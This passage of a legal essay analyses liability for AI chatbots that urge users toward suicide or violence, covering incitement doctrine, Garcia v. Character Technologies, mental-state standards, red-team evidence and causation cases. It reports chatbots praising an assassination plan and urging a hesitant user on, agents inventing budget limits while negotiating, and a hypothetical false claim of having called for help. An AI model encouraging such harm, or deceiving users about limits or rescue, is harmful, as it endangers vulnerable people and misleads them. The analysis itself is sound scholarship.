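The California court reasoned that a more serious crime can be further ahead and still count as imminent, which indirectly makes gravity part of the test again. A fixed date also seems to make a finding of imminence more likely. In the animal rights case, an email urging supporters to flood a company's computer systems at a stated time did qualify as incitement.

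In the attack parallel, a court following these decisions would probably concentrate on the last messages before the attack and treat the earlier weeks as background. Messages urging the attack could meet the imminence requirement if sent that morning, but probably not if sent three weeks earlier, unless they referred to a particular day. The "glacial" influence of the weeks between would hardly count, though it may have done more than the final message to make the man willing.

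In one respect, likelihood is easier to judge here than at the Klan rally, because the man has told the chatbot about his plan and his doubts, while a speaker has to guess a crowd's mood. But a chatbot has many such conversations. If it sends the same approving reply to 50,000 people who have described a plan, and one in a thousand acts on it, the reply contributes to 50 attacks or deaths, even though harm is very unlikely in any one conversation. A court that judged each conversation separately could find that none of the replies was incitement, but an evaluator should count all 50 attacks or deaths.

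Incitement also requires intention. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that recklessness is enough for threats, but it did not relax the rule for incitement. A chatbot's reply may not reflect anyone's intention.

### Measuring imminence by cause

Green argues that courts should treat a harm as imminent if few causal steps remain between the words and the harm, however long those steps take. One model is an 1852 New York case in which a supplier sold deadly poison in a jar labelled as a mild medicine. The jar might stand on a shelf for months, but the danger existed from the start because somebody only had to use the contents in the ordinary way.

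A second model comes from Judge Richard Posner, who imagined government agents setting up a counterfeiting operation for a man so that he only had to press a button. Green adapts this into a test for speech, under which a crime is causally imminent if the person who committed it would not have been in a position to do so without the speaker's help. The contract killers' manual meets this test, even though it was published ten years before the murders. Posting a woman's private details on a forum whose users are known to harass people also meets it.

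Green thinks judges are already moving this way without admitting it, much as they once did with dangerous products. New York courts used to allow some claims only if a product was "inherently dangerous", a test they held was met by a coffee urn but not by a steam boiler that exploded. In 1916 the state's highest court abandoned the distinction and asked instead whether the injury was foreseeable. Green argues that temporal imminence is similarly confused, and that causal imminence would better explain the courts' decisions.

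The rulings are inconsistent, but Green's selection of cases makes them look more so. Several of the decisions that Green lists as findings of imminence did not depend on imminence. In *Rice*, the court treated the manual's instructions as assistance, to which the *Brandenburg* test did not apply, and other courts have taken much the same view of people who help to prepare false tax returns. Without those cases, the main remaining contradiction is that courts have treated three weeks as too long a delay for imminence but accepted a delay of five weeks.

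Causal imminence would also protect less speech than a strict temporal rule. Green concedes this but replies that courts do not follow such a rule, so the fair comparison is with their current, inconsistent practice. This reply is weaker because Green's own sorting of the cases appears to classify the Klan rally in *Brandenburg* as causally imminent, along with preachers who taught that the Bible commands parents to break truancy laws. Brandenburg would then lose under the theory, which makes it hard to call the theory an interpretation of *Brandenburg*.

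Judging imminence in hindsight is also a problem for speakers, who need to know what they may say before they say it. Green discusses a gunman who killed five people at a Maryland newspaper in 2018, two days after a right-wing writer said that he couldn't wait for vigilantes to shoot journalists. Green considers the actual link too weak, but would find causal imminence if the gunman had, for example, "liked" the writer's post. Whether the writer's words were protected would then depend on a stranger's later reaction to them. AI developers would face the same problem, because they have to decide which replies to prevent before anyone has acted on them.

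The theory applies less widely to chatbots than it first seems to. Green leaves the violent games protected, so gradual influence would still not count. Because the test concerns whether a person was in a position to act, it fits version A, where a factual answer may supply what the man lacks. In version C, he may already have everything he needs except the will. One could treat his doubts as the last obstacle and say the urging removed it, but this stretches a test about ability to cover motivation. Evaluators could still borrow the underlying question by recording, for each reply, which obstacles remained between the user and the act, including any doubts, and whether the reply removed any of them.

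### When the act is not a crime

*Brandenburg* refers to "lawless action", and the Minnesota court held in *Melchert-Dinkel* that urging suicide is not incitement, because suicide is not a crime. On that reading, the incitement exception does not cover someone who urges another person to kill himself and intends him to do it, even if the death is imminent and likely.

Arguments beyond the wording of the test also support limiting the incitement exception to speech in favour of unlawful acts. The Supreme Court treats the exceptions to free speech as a short list of historic categories and is reluctant to add to it. It would also be strange if the state had more power over speech in favour of lawful acts than over speech in favour of crimes. A speaker may tell a crowd that it should one day burn down the courthouse, so it seems he may also tell it that it should one day do something legal.

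But whether an act is a crime is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Legislatures stopped punishing suicide because punishing someone who has just tried to die is cruel and does little good, not because they thought the deaths unimportant. Brandeis's reasoning applies to suicide at least as well as to riots, since nobody can answer the speaker after the listener is dead. The literal reading would also, perversely, let a state bring urging suicide within the exception by making suicide a crime again, which would mean prosecuting survivors in order to reach the people who had urged them. As policy, these objections seem stronger to me than the case for the literal reading, but American judges are more likely to follow the wording.

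Courts have sometimes applied the *Brandenburg* test to self-inflicted harm. Green's collection includes a suit over the song "Suicide Solution" and another over a magazine article about a dangerous sexual practice. The defendants won both on other grounds, so the cases do not settle whether the test's requirement of "lawless" action rules out such claims.

Injuring oneself is not generally a crime either, so an American copy of section 184 of the Online Safety Act could not safely rest on the incitement exception. The Massachusetts court that upheld Michelle Carter's conviction treated her words as part of the crime of manslaughter, but that reasoning applies only where the words are part of a separate crime. Otherwise the law would have to pass strict scrutiny, which Minnesota's ban on encouragement failed. English law does not face this obstacle, because free expression there is a qualified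 right that Parliament may restrict in proportion to a legitimate aim.

American law therefore treats the two versions of the invented case differently. "Do it tonight" may be punishable if the man plans to attack a colleague and protected if he plans to kill himself. An evaluator has no reason to copy that difference, because a death is equally serious whether or not the act that causes it is a crime.

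### The Rabat test

International human rights law offers a test with more parts. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012), which experts adopted in Morocco after a series of workshops run by the UN human rights office, contains six criteria for deciding when such speech is serious enough to be a crime. They were not written for self-harm or for machines, but most of them have a counterpart in a conversation with a chatbot:

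| Criterion | Possible counterpart for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Context | What the user has said about his plans and state of mind |
| Speaker | Whether the chatbot presents itself as, say, a therapist or a partner |
| Intent | No clear counterpart |
| Content and form | How directly the reply urges the act |
| Extent and magnitude | How many users receive such replies, and how often |
| Likelihood, including imminence | How close the user is to acting, and how far the reply would move him |

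The Rabat test includes imminence, but as one aspect of likelihood rather than a separate requirement as in *Brandenburg*. UN guidance quoted by the Carter Center lists the last criterion as "likelihood, including imminence", and a one-page summary from Faith4Rights (2022) describes incitement in terms of an imminent risk. A court applying the test can consider how imminent the harm was, along with who was speaking and to how many people.

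According to Faith4Rights, a statement should meet all six criteria before it amounts to a criminal offence, because restrictions on expression must remain exceptional. A high score on one criterion therefore doesn't make up for a low score on another. A private chat could fail on extent alone. The free speech organisation Article 19 includes the public nature of the expression under extent in its own six-part version, and a conversation with one user is among the least public forms of speech.

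Evaluators are not deciding criminal liability, so the criteria are more useful to them as a description of test conditions. Evaluators could vary the context, the chatbot's role and how close the user is to acting, and measure how often the chatbot encourages harm under each condition. A chatbot that behaves well when a stranger asks an abstract question may behave worse when it is playing a devoted partner three weeks into a conversation.

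### Garcia v. Character Technologies

All of this assumes that a chatbot's output counts as speech under the First Amendment. If it doesn't, a court can apply the ordinary law of negligence or defective products without using *Brandenburg*. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to consider this question in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*

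Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. According to her complaint, he had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app, mostly ones imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*, and had become dependent on them. It says he exchanged messages with one moments before he died. In the lines quoted in Conway's order, the chatbot asks him to come home to it and does not mention death. On that account, his death followed almost immediately, but the quoted words do not explicitly urge suicide, so the exchange would be hard to fit into an incitement test even if suicide were a crime.

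The companies asked Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge takes the complaint's factual allegations as true and decides whether they could support a legal claim, so the order contains no findings about what happened. The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, Character Technologies pointed out that courts had consistently dismissed suits blaming media companies for speech, including speech that had allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide.

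Conway accepted part of the argument. Because the chatbot is not a person, it has no constitutional rights of its own, but the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend the rights of young male customers.

The company then had to show that its users were receiving speech, and at this stage it failed to. It had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that the question was how chatbots resemble protected media, not whether they do. Games are protected because they communicate ideas. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Barrett doubted whether any human makes an expressive choice when a social media company leaves it to an AI system to decide which posts are "hateful". Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like that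 system's decisions than like a message someone had decided to send.

Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". Courthouse News reported that she had said large language models are not speech, but she did not go that far. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, says that with the words "at this stage" she seemed to invite the company to try again once there was evidence. Conway did not apply the *Brandenburg* test.

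Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the judge dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. Design claims may avoid the free speech question altogether. The parties later settled on confidential terms, so the case ended without a final answer.

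### Whose speech it could be

Salib goes further than Conway in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. Protected speech needs a speaker with rights who is communicating something, and Salib argues that no candidate qualifies. The AI system has no constitutional rights. Its creators did not write the reply, could not have predicted it and might well disagree with it, because such systems are meant to be able to say almost anything. Their relationship to its output is roughly that of parents to what their child says. Users are not the speakers either, since they ask a question to get something they had not thought of themselves. A company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so if none of them is speaking, the company isn't either.

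Other scholars disagree. According to Salib, Lamo and Calo attribute AI output to the programmers, Sunstein attributes it to the users, and Massaro and Norton think existing law does not rule out rights for AI systems themselves.

The weakest step in Salib's argument concerns creators. A company cannot foresee each reply, but it decides some of what its chatbot will and won't say. When it trains the system never to praise a suicide plan, it deliberately excludes a message, and Barrett treated that kind of exclusion as expressive when a platform writes it into an algorithm. The refusal may well be the company's speech, even if a sentence the system composes for one user is not. This would give more protection to the replies a company chose than to the ones it failed to prevent, which seems right.

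A company would also take a risk by claiming the output as its own speech, because a plaintiff will then say that the company encouraged the user. The company can avoid admitting that the words are its own by relying on the users' right to listen, as the defendants did in *Garcia*.

Conway's critics think she made the question harder than it is. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that a system that answers people in words is engaged in speech and that the ruling was mistaken. The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, a free speech advocacy group, complains that the order "presumes non-expressiveness" and overlooks many of the people whose rights are at stake. It warns that early rulings on a new medium can become the default for decades. FIRE was asking for an early appeal because, as its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, a defendant has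 no automatic right to appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case.

The listener's right is the critics' best argument because it does not depend on identifying a speaker. Conway herself cited Justice Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech", not speakers. A student who asks about Hume's defence of suicide has the same interest in the answer whether it comes from a professor or a machine, and a government that could freely censor the machine could stop her from learning a great deal.

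It is much less clear that the man in version C has an interest in being urged to die after he has said he is having doubts. But American courts do not usually weigh the value of each remark. If output counts as fully protected speech, the urging gets the same protection as the summary of Hume unless an exception applies, and the incitement exception may not cover suicide. Salib proposes recognising the listener's interest but protecting it less than a speaker's. The state could then restrict dangerous replies without being free to restrict everything else. This fits the two cases better than all-or-nothing protection does, although courts would have to draw a line they have had little practice in drawing.

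The First Amendment restrains governments, so none of this prevents a developer from deciding that its chatbot must never urge a user to die, or from withholding a model that does so too often. A statute imposing the same threshold, however, would be subject to the First Amendment. If the output is fully protected, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny, and the legislature would be wise to limit the rule to direct urging of users who have disclosed a plan. On Salib's view, the legislature would have more freedom to regulate and might also be able to cover the praise in version B.

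## Intention and recklessness when the speaker is a machine

Even where the First Amendment lets a legislature punish the urging in version C, a prosecutor has to prove someone's state of mind. Some offences require that the speaker wanted the crime to happen, while others require only that the speaker saw a risk and carried on. The company behind a chatbot will hardly ever meet the stricter requirement but could meet the looser one.

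### A ladder of mental elements

These offences run from the most demanding mental element to the least:

| Mental element | Example | What the prosecution must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Section 44, England and Wales | The speaker meant to encourage or assist a crime |
| Belief | Section 45, England and Wales | The speaker believed that the crime would happen and that the act would encourage or assist it |
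| Belief about several crimes | Section 46, England and Wales | The speaker believed that at least one of several crimes would happen, without knowing which |
| Recklessness | Counselling a crime in Canada, threats in the US | The speaker knew of a serious, unjustified risk and went ahead |
| Negligence | Negligent homicide under the Model Penal Code | The speaker should have seen the risk, and the lapse was gross |

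Section 46 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007* would cover a driver who drops off a man carrying a crowbar outside a house, sure that he will either burgle it or attack the owner. The driver's belief can also be conditional, for instance that the man will burgle the house if nobody is at home. In its *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007* (2013), Parliament's Justice Committee echoed the Court of Appeal in calling the offences in sections 44 to 46 "tortuous".

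The belief offences matter for chatbots because a company with millions of users can predict harm that it could not foresee from any single conversation. Suppose its staff know that some users who describe a planned attack go on to commit it, and that the chatbot praises such plans in one conversation in a hundred. They may then believe that attacks will happen and that the chatbot will encourage some of them, which comes close to what section 45 requires. A prosecutor would still have to show that the staff thought an attack would happen, not just that it might, and that releasing the chatbot was itself an act of encouragement. The company could also argue that it acted reasonably, a defence that takes account of the company's purpose and the seriousness of the crime.

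The belief offences have no equivalent for encouraging suicide. Someone who is sure that their words will encourage a suicide, but does not intend it, is therefore harder to convict than someone equally sure of encouraging a burglary, although a jury might treat that certainty as evidence of intention.

### Recklessness about what the listener will do

Under Canadian law, recklessness can be enough to convict someone of encouraging a crime. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Hamilton* (2005) concerned René Hamilton, who emailed more than 300 people to advertise software that generated working credit card numbers. He made at least 20 sales. Buyers also received files on making bombs and breaking into houses, which the emails had not mentioned. Prosecutors charged him with counselling fraud, burglary and two explosives offences, although nobody had committed any of these crimes. The trial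 judge acquitted him on every count. On the fraud count, she explained that his "motivation was monetary".

The Supreme Court voted six to three to order a new trial for counselling fraud, because the trial judge had confused motive with intention. Hamilton's motive was money, but he set out to get it by encouraging people to use false card numbers. The majority also held that a person is guilty, even without intending the crime to be committed, if they knowingly counsel it while aware of an unjustified risk that someone is "in fact likely" to commit it as a result. Justice Charron, dissenting, thought recklessness was too low a standard for an offence aimed purely at speech, and would have required an intention to persuade.

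Hamilton's emails disclaimed liability for whatever buyers did. The trial judge thought this strengthened the message, because readers would learn from it that using the numbers was illegal and that they should be careful. Terms of use that forbid harm might not help a company whose chatbot encourages it.

Hamilton's ignorance did help him. He testified that he had seen a list of the files' titles but had never read the ones on bombs and burglary, and the trial judge found that he did not intend anybody to act on them. His acquittals on the charges over those files stood. A developer could make a similar argument about a reply that no employee has read.

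The American counterpart is *Counterman*, which accepted recklessness for threats. According to Howe's *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute*, Billy Counterman sent a musician disturbing messages for years, some suggesting that she should die, and opened a new Facebook account whenever she blocked him. A Colorado court convicted him of stalking and sentenced him to four and a half years in prison, without asking whether he knew how the messages would come across. The US Supreme Court threw out the conviction by seven votes to two, holding that the state had to show at least that he knew others could regard his messages as threatening violence and sent them anyway. Justice Kagan reasoned that people who fear misjudging the line, or being prosecuted by mistake, will keep quiet about things they have a right to say.

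The Free Speech Center's *Counterman v. Colorado (2023)* notes that the Court kept the intention requirement for incitement. It did so because such speech is often, in words quoted by Legal Insurrection, "a hair's-breadth away from political 'advocacy'", especially strong protest against the government. Libel of a private person requires only negligence, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog.

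On that reasoning, a private message urging a man to kill himself has more in common with a threat than with a speech at a rally. It is aimed at one person and contributes almost nothing to public debate, so recklessness ought to be enough for liability. But *Counterman* did not create a category for such messages. If the man were instead planning to attack someone else, the case for requiring intention would be stronger if his target were a politician and his motive a policy, because the conversation might contain real political argument.

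Hamilton knew what his advertisement said, and Counterman knew what his messages said. The courts asked whether they had ignored a risk that other people would respond in a certain way. A chatbot developer usually does not know that a particular message exists. To find the developer reckless, a court would also have to ask whether somebody ignored the risk that the system would produce such a message.

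### The argument that nobody is guilty

Scholars call the resulting problem a "responsibility gap". Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, analyses it for AI agents that hire people through online job platforms to carry out parts of a crime. Applied to encouragement, the argument runs:

1. Encouraging a crime or a suicide is an offence only if somebody has a guilty mind.
2. The law recognises no guilty mind in an AI system.
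3. The people who built the system did not intend any particular message.
4. So when a chatbot encourages a death, nobody is guilty.

Krook's real example resembles version B of the attack parallel. Jaswant Singh Chail told a Replika companion chatbot that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and it replied that this was "very wise". Police later found him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence and arrested him. Krook thinks a human who had typed the chatbot's replies would probably have been guilty as an accomplice. That is plausible if the person meant to encourage Chail, but the words alone would not establish guilt.

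Krook also assesses whether a user, an AI agent, a developer and a hired worker would be liable in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 results, one is clear liability, for a user who orders a crime. Ten depend on what the person knew or intended, and nine are no liability. This makes the liability gap look wider than it is, because five of those nine are for the AI agent itself. A gap exists only where no human is liable, and in each scenario at least the hired worker might be guilty.

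The premise that liability requires a guilty mind is broadly right, but recklessness can be enough without intention. Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction rested on recklessness. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) point to the Model Penal Code's offence of recklessly endangering another person, which does not require anyone to be hurt. They suggest that legislatures could write similar offences for releasing inadequately controlled AI systems. Prosecutors would not have to prove intention, as they usually must for encouragement offences, or causation, as they must for manslaughter. Such an offence could also cover much ordinary software development, and Gervais and Nay accept that it would have to be narrow. The GUARD Act, a US bill on chatbots, uses "knowing or reckless" wording.

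Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent has never described anyone's inner experience. Courts infer it from conduct and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to see whether AI agents behave in ways from which a court might infer purpose. In one, an agent had to build a web server despite missing software, blocked ports and other faults. Across 50 trials, it often changed its methods but never its goal. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times, and some claimed budget limits that nobody had given them.

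These agents persistently pursued goals that a person had assigned. Nobody assigned the chatbot in version C the goal of a man's death, so we cannot learn much about it from the experiments. A closer test would be whether the chatbot returns to the plan after the man changes the subject, or finds new arguments when he resists.

Even a chatbot that did both would not be a sensible defendant. Gervais and Nay reject criminal liability for AI systems because punishment requires someone whom it makes sense to blame. Krook adds the practical objection that if a court banned one instance of a model, the user could open another chat window. Banning the whole model would penalise users even where nothing had gone wrong. The premise therefore holds, but it rules out only the chatbot as a defendant.

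*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) helps explain why a reply is so hard to trace to anyone's decision. A language model generates text by prediction, so it can produce harmful statements that appear nowhere in its training data. The result depends on that data, on how developers trained the system and partly on chance. Even an employee who had read all the training data might never have seen anything like version C. A prosecutor who had to prove that an employee intended the message would therefore have very little evidence. Henderson and colleagues see many obstacles to liability, but they oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability.

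People can know that a system will produce a certain kind of message without knowing its wording or who will receive it. A factory owner who learns that one jar in a thousand contains broken glass is reckless if he ships the jars, even though he does not know which customer will be cut. The absence of an intended message rules out offences that require intention, but not recklessness if someone at the company knew what the system tended to do.

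The conclusion that nobody is guilty is therefore too broad. There is a gap in liability for the English offence of encouraging suicide, because it requires intention, and for American incitement. The gap is much narrower for manslaughter, where causation is the harder problem.

### A user who aims a chatbot at someone else

There may be no gap if the user has the intention that everyone else lacks. Suppose a woman sets up a companion chatbot, instructs it to win her former husband's trust and persuade him to kill himself, and sends him the link. She writes none of the messages, but she intends them to have that effect.

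English courts have long convicted people who commit crimes through someone who does not know what is happening. Krook gives the example of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and handed the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, though his wife had handed over the apple. A chatbot is an easier case, since a court can treat it as a tool, like a recorded message.

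The Serious Crime Act has a rule for people who arrange for someone else to do the encouraging, but it applies only when that someone is a "person". A prosecutor can avoid this difficulty by treating what the woman herself did, setting up the chatbot and sending the link, as the encouragement. The same approach works under the Suicide Act.

She is harder to convict if the chatbot goes further than she wanted, for example if she told it only to humiliate him and it urged him to die. Krook would hold a user responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if the user foresaw it as possible, but the UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Jogee*, so her foresight alone would not be enough. If she wanted him humiliated but alive, the encouragement offence would not apply, however cruel her instructions were.

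### Judging AI systems by an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that the law presume an AI program to intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, instead of looking for an actual intention behind its words. They would also hold the people and companies who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care, even where a human speaker would be liable only if they acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness. Users who write prompts do have intentions, so the ordinary rules would largely still apply to them.

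Their main example is a chatbot that defames someone by inventing a criminal record, which they compare to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. The developer should have chosen training data carefully, filtered harmful output, tested the system and kept it up to date. The developer should also have warned users when the risk of false statements was high, though a warning would not excuse a poor design. The same duties would apply to the developer of a chatbot that praises suicide plans.

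Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give a chatbot the leniency that the law gives human speakers. *Counterman* protected people who speak carelessly because fear of prosecution would silence others, but a chatbot has no such fear and no political liberty to protect.

The weakness of this argument is that liability can deter a developer even if it can't deter a chatbot. A company that faces damages for every unreasonable reply about suicide may have its chatbot refuse to discuss the subject. That would be a loss to a student trying to understand Hume on suicide, and to someone who needs to talk in the middle of the night. Ayres and Balkin reply that free speech protection is generally the same whether it rests on the rights of speakers or of listeners. But if so, the listener's right would seem to include the usual protection for careless speech, and a court could apply the test to the company's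 state of mind.

Their proposal still works well for damages and regulation, where the aim is to reduce risk and prison is not a possible penalty. American law already applies objective tests to some commercial speech. Justice Barrett's dissent in *Counterman* noted that the government may stop misleading advertising without proving the advertiser knew it would deceive. A court could also reduce the pressure towards silence by treating a needlessly cold refusal as a failure of care. Imprisoning an engineer for ordinary carelessness would be much harder to justify, since even negligent homicide requires a gross lapse.

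### What a developer's own records prove

Recklessness depends on what somebody actually knew, and AI companies produce plenty of evidence of what they knew. Developers "red-team" their systems, meaning they deliberately try to provoke harmful output. Henderson and colleagues report that OpenAI's safety team found early versions of a model readily answering questions about self-harm, money laundering and mass killing. A company with such results cannot plausibly say that the possibility never occurred to it. Krook treats internal tests and audits as possible evidence that a developer foresaw a crime. Gervais and Nay expect courts to increasingly apply recklessness to documented risks in high-risk settings, and to reserve negligence for risks not yet documented.

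Suppose a company runs version C 400 times before release, and the chatbot urges the man on in six runs, or 1.5%. At that rate, if 10,000 users a month express similar doubts, the chatbot would urge about 150 of them to go ahead. An executive who reads that result and releases the system unchanged has consciously taken the risk. A court would still have to decide whether the risk was unjustifiable, given the product's benefits and how easily the company could have reduced it.

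Suppose the company retrains the system and finds no urging in another 400 runs. This is good evidence that it took the problem seriously, but it does not show that the risk has gone. With 95% confidence, the result rules out only rates above about 0.75%, and a rate of 0.75% would still mean 75 users a month. The result also would not show much about the third week of a conversation if every run started a new one.

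The date of a result matters too. A failure discovered in June does not prove that anyone knew about it in March. But keeping a chatbot running is a continuing choice, so the June result counts when a court considers what the company did in July.

Companies often object that red-team testers use strange prompts that ordinary users would never write. Complaints and incident reports can answer that objection. A mother who sends in the messages she found on her son's phone has shown that the failure can happen in ordinary use. One complaint may be mistaken or go unread. But if ten people send transcripts of the same failure, and nothing changes after a manager reads them, a prosecutor has fairly strong evidence of conscious disregard.

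A company that never tests its system has fewer damaging documents, which gives it an incentive not to test. Gervais and Nay address this problem with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats deliberately avoiding knowledge as equivalent to having it. Under the Model Penal Code, a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. If a company chose not to test when testing was practicable, a court may infer that the company suspected what it would find.

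That works against a company that suspected a problem. A company that simply never looked for one would be negligent at most, and so might be safer from prosecution than a competitor that tested thoroughly but acted slowly. A legal duty to test and keep the results would remove much of that advantage. Evaluators can help by recording who received each result, when, and what the company changed, because a failure rate alone cannot show whether anybody ignored it.

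## Causation when another person makes the final choice

Even if a company's records show that its managers ignored a known risk, a manslaughter charge would still depend on causation. Courts in England and the United States start from the rule that if an adult makes a free and informed decision to do something, the person who persuaded them did not cause it.

### Factual and legal causation

Conduct is a factual cause of a death if the death would not have happened without it, but too many things pass this test. In *R v Wallace* (2018), an English murder case, the Court of Appeal noted that even the defendant and the victim having met would pass it.

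Legal causation covers only the causes for which the law will hold somebody responsible. In an English homicide case, the main question is whether the defendant's acts made a significant contribution to the death. "Significant" means only more than negligible, and the acts need not be the sole or main cause. The man in the invented case has lost his job and sleeps badly, and both may contribute to his death, but the messages could still be a cause.

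Courts also ask whether the victim's reaction to the defendant's conduct was foreseeable. In a 1971 case, a woman jumped from a moving car to escape the driver's advances, and the court found the driver guilty of causing her injuries. He would have avoided liability only if her reaction had been so "daft" that no reasonable person could have foreseen it.

### The intervening act rule

The classic account of the rule on free choices is *Causation in the Law* (second edition, 1985), by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They argued that people looking for the cause of a harm trace events backwards until they reach a deliberate human act, and seldom look behind it. Suppose a walker drops a cigarette and sets some bracken alight. The flames are dying when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. The walker's carelessness was necessary for the fire,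 but most people would say the stranger caused it.

Hart and Honoré treated persuasion as a different kind of connection from physical causation. A person who gives in to advice or a bribe acts because somebody else's words gave him a reason to, and the speaker may well share the blame. Glanville Williams, a leading scholar of English criminal law, made the same point in a passage that the Court of Appeal reproduced in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026). Williams wrote that urging may make an act very much more likely, but does not cause it in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil.

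Williams thought that complicity existed because, if a hired killer's free choice breaks the chain of causation, the law needs some other way to punish the person who hired him. Complicity does not cover a person who encourages a suicide, because suicide is not a crime.

The House of Lords, then the highest court in the UK, applied the rule strictly in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. According to *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), a note on the case, the man had asked for something to make him sleep, and Kennedy had told him to take care not to go to sleep permanently. The Lords quashed Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter. Answering a question from the Court of Appeal, they held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when "a fully informed and responsible adult" freely takes the drug himself.

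The judges listed exceptions to the rule for people who are young, vulnerable or not fully responsible for their actions, and for choices made under duress or necessity, or because of deception or a mistake. Most of the argument over a death linked to a chatbot would probably concern these exceptions.

The courts returned to deception in 2026, in the case of Benjamin Field. Field had pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher aged 69, and persuaded him to change his will. Farquhar died in 2015 after drinking whisky and taking a sedative. Field admitted deceiving him and secretly drugging him on earlier occasions, but denied killing him. A jury convicted Field of murder in 2019, after the judge told them that they could treat the whisky as a cause of death even if Farquhar had agreed to drink it, unless Farquhar knew that Field meant it to kill him.

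The Court of Appeal quashed Field's murder conviction in April 2026 because Farquhar knew that he was drinking whisky, and Field's secret wish did not change what he was drinking. The judges contrasted this with a weak swimmer who enters the water because a friend has falsely promised to rescue him, a lie that makes the swim more dangerous than the swimmer believes. They also said the murder charge would be straightforward if Field had secretly given Farquhar the sedative, intending him to drink and die, because Farquhar would not have known the danger. According to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*, the UK Supreme Court unanimously upheld the decision in December and confirmed that *Kennedy* remains good law. Field now faces a retrial.

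A chatbot can make a false promise of rescue, even though it has no secret wish of the kind prosecutors attributed to Field. If it tells a user that it has alerted the emergency services when it cannot, and he takes a risk because he expects help, his position is close to the swimmer's. An evaluator should therefore record false statements about danger or rescue separately from encouragement.

### When the defendant leaves the victim little choice

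*Wallace* is the main English decision that limits the rule. Berlinah Wallace threw acid over her former partner, Mark van Dongen, in 2015. He spent 14 months in hospital, paralysed, disfigured and in constant pain, and then moved to Belgium, where doctors told him the paralysis was permanent. He asked for euthanasia, and the doctors lawfully ended his life. The trial judge withdrew the murder charge from the jury because his request and the doctors' actions were free and voluntary.

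The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling and ordered a new trial. It held that a jury could find that van Dongen's decision was a direct response to his injuries, and so not the "free and unfettered" choice that breaks the chain of causation. Belgian law required his request to be voluntary, but that did not settle whether it was voluntary under English homicide law. The judges distinguished *Kennedy* because Kennedy had not forced a terrible choice on the drug user. At the retrial in 2018, the jury acquitted Wallace of murder and convicted her of the acid attack. Juries do not give reasons, so the verdict does not show what this jury thought about causation.

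Some scholars argue that *Wallace* departed from *Kennedy* and made people responsible for other people's choices. This criticism has some force, since van Dongen fully understood his situation and repeated his request over a month. But the two decisions are compatible if *Wallace* is limited to defendants whose own wrongdoing caused the suffering the victim wanted to escape.

Words alone seldom cause suffering on that scale, though years of cruelty might. When the Court of Appeal allowed the prosecution to appeal in Field's case, it mentioned recent homicide charges over suicides that followed long domestic abuse. Three organisations, including the Centre for Women's Justice, intervened in the appeal, according to the UK Supreme Court's *R v Field* (2026).

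*Wallace* will be difficult to apply to most conversations with a chatbot, because the judges stressed that van Dongen had no earlier suicidal tendency to blur the link between the attack and his death. Many people who discuss suicide with a chatbot were already thinking about it when they began. A family would have a stronger argument if the records showed that the user had no suicidal thoughts at first and grew despairing during the conversations.

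### Commonwealth v. Carter

Conrad Roy was 18 when he died in July 2014, and his girlfriend, Michelle Carter, was 17. They rarely met and kept in touch mainly by text message. He had attempted suicide several times, each time stopping or seeking rescue. At first Carter urged him to get professional help, but after he refused, she began helping him plan his death. She dismissed his worries about his family, scolded him for delaying and made him promise to go through with it.

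On the evening of 12 July, he began a suicide attempt in his truck. Phone records showed two calls between them, each lasting more than 40 minutes, but nobody recorded the conversations. According to a message Carter sent a friend two months later, he became frightened and got out, and she told him to get back in. He got back in, she did not call for help, and he died.

In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2016), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided only that there was enough evidence for a trial, a much lower standard than proof of guilt. Carter's lawyers argued that words can never overcome a person's will to live, and that Roy's decision to get back into his truck was an intervening act. The court rejected both arguments, reasoning that if Carter's pressure had overcome Roy's will, his return to the truck was not an independent choice and did not break the chain of causation.

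#### Self-causation

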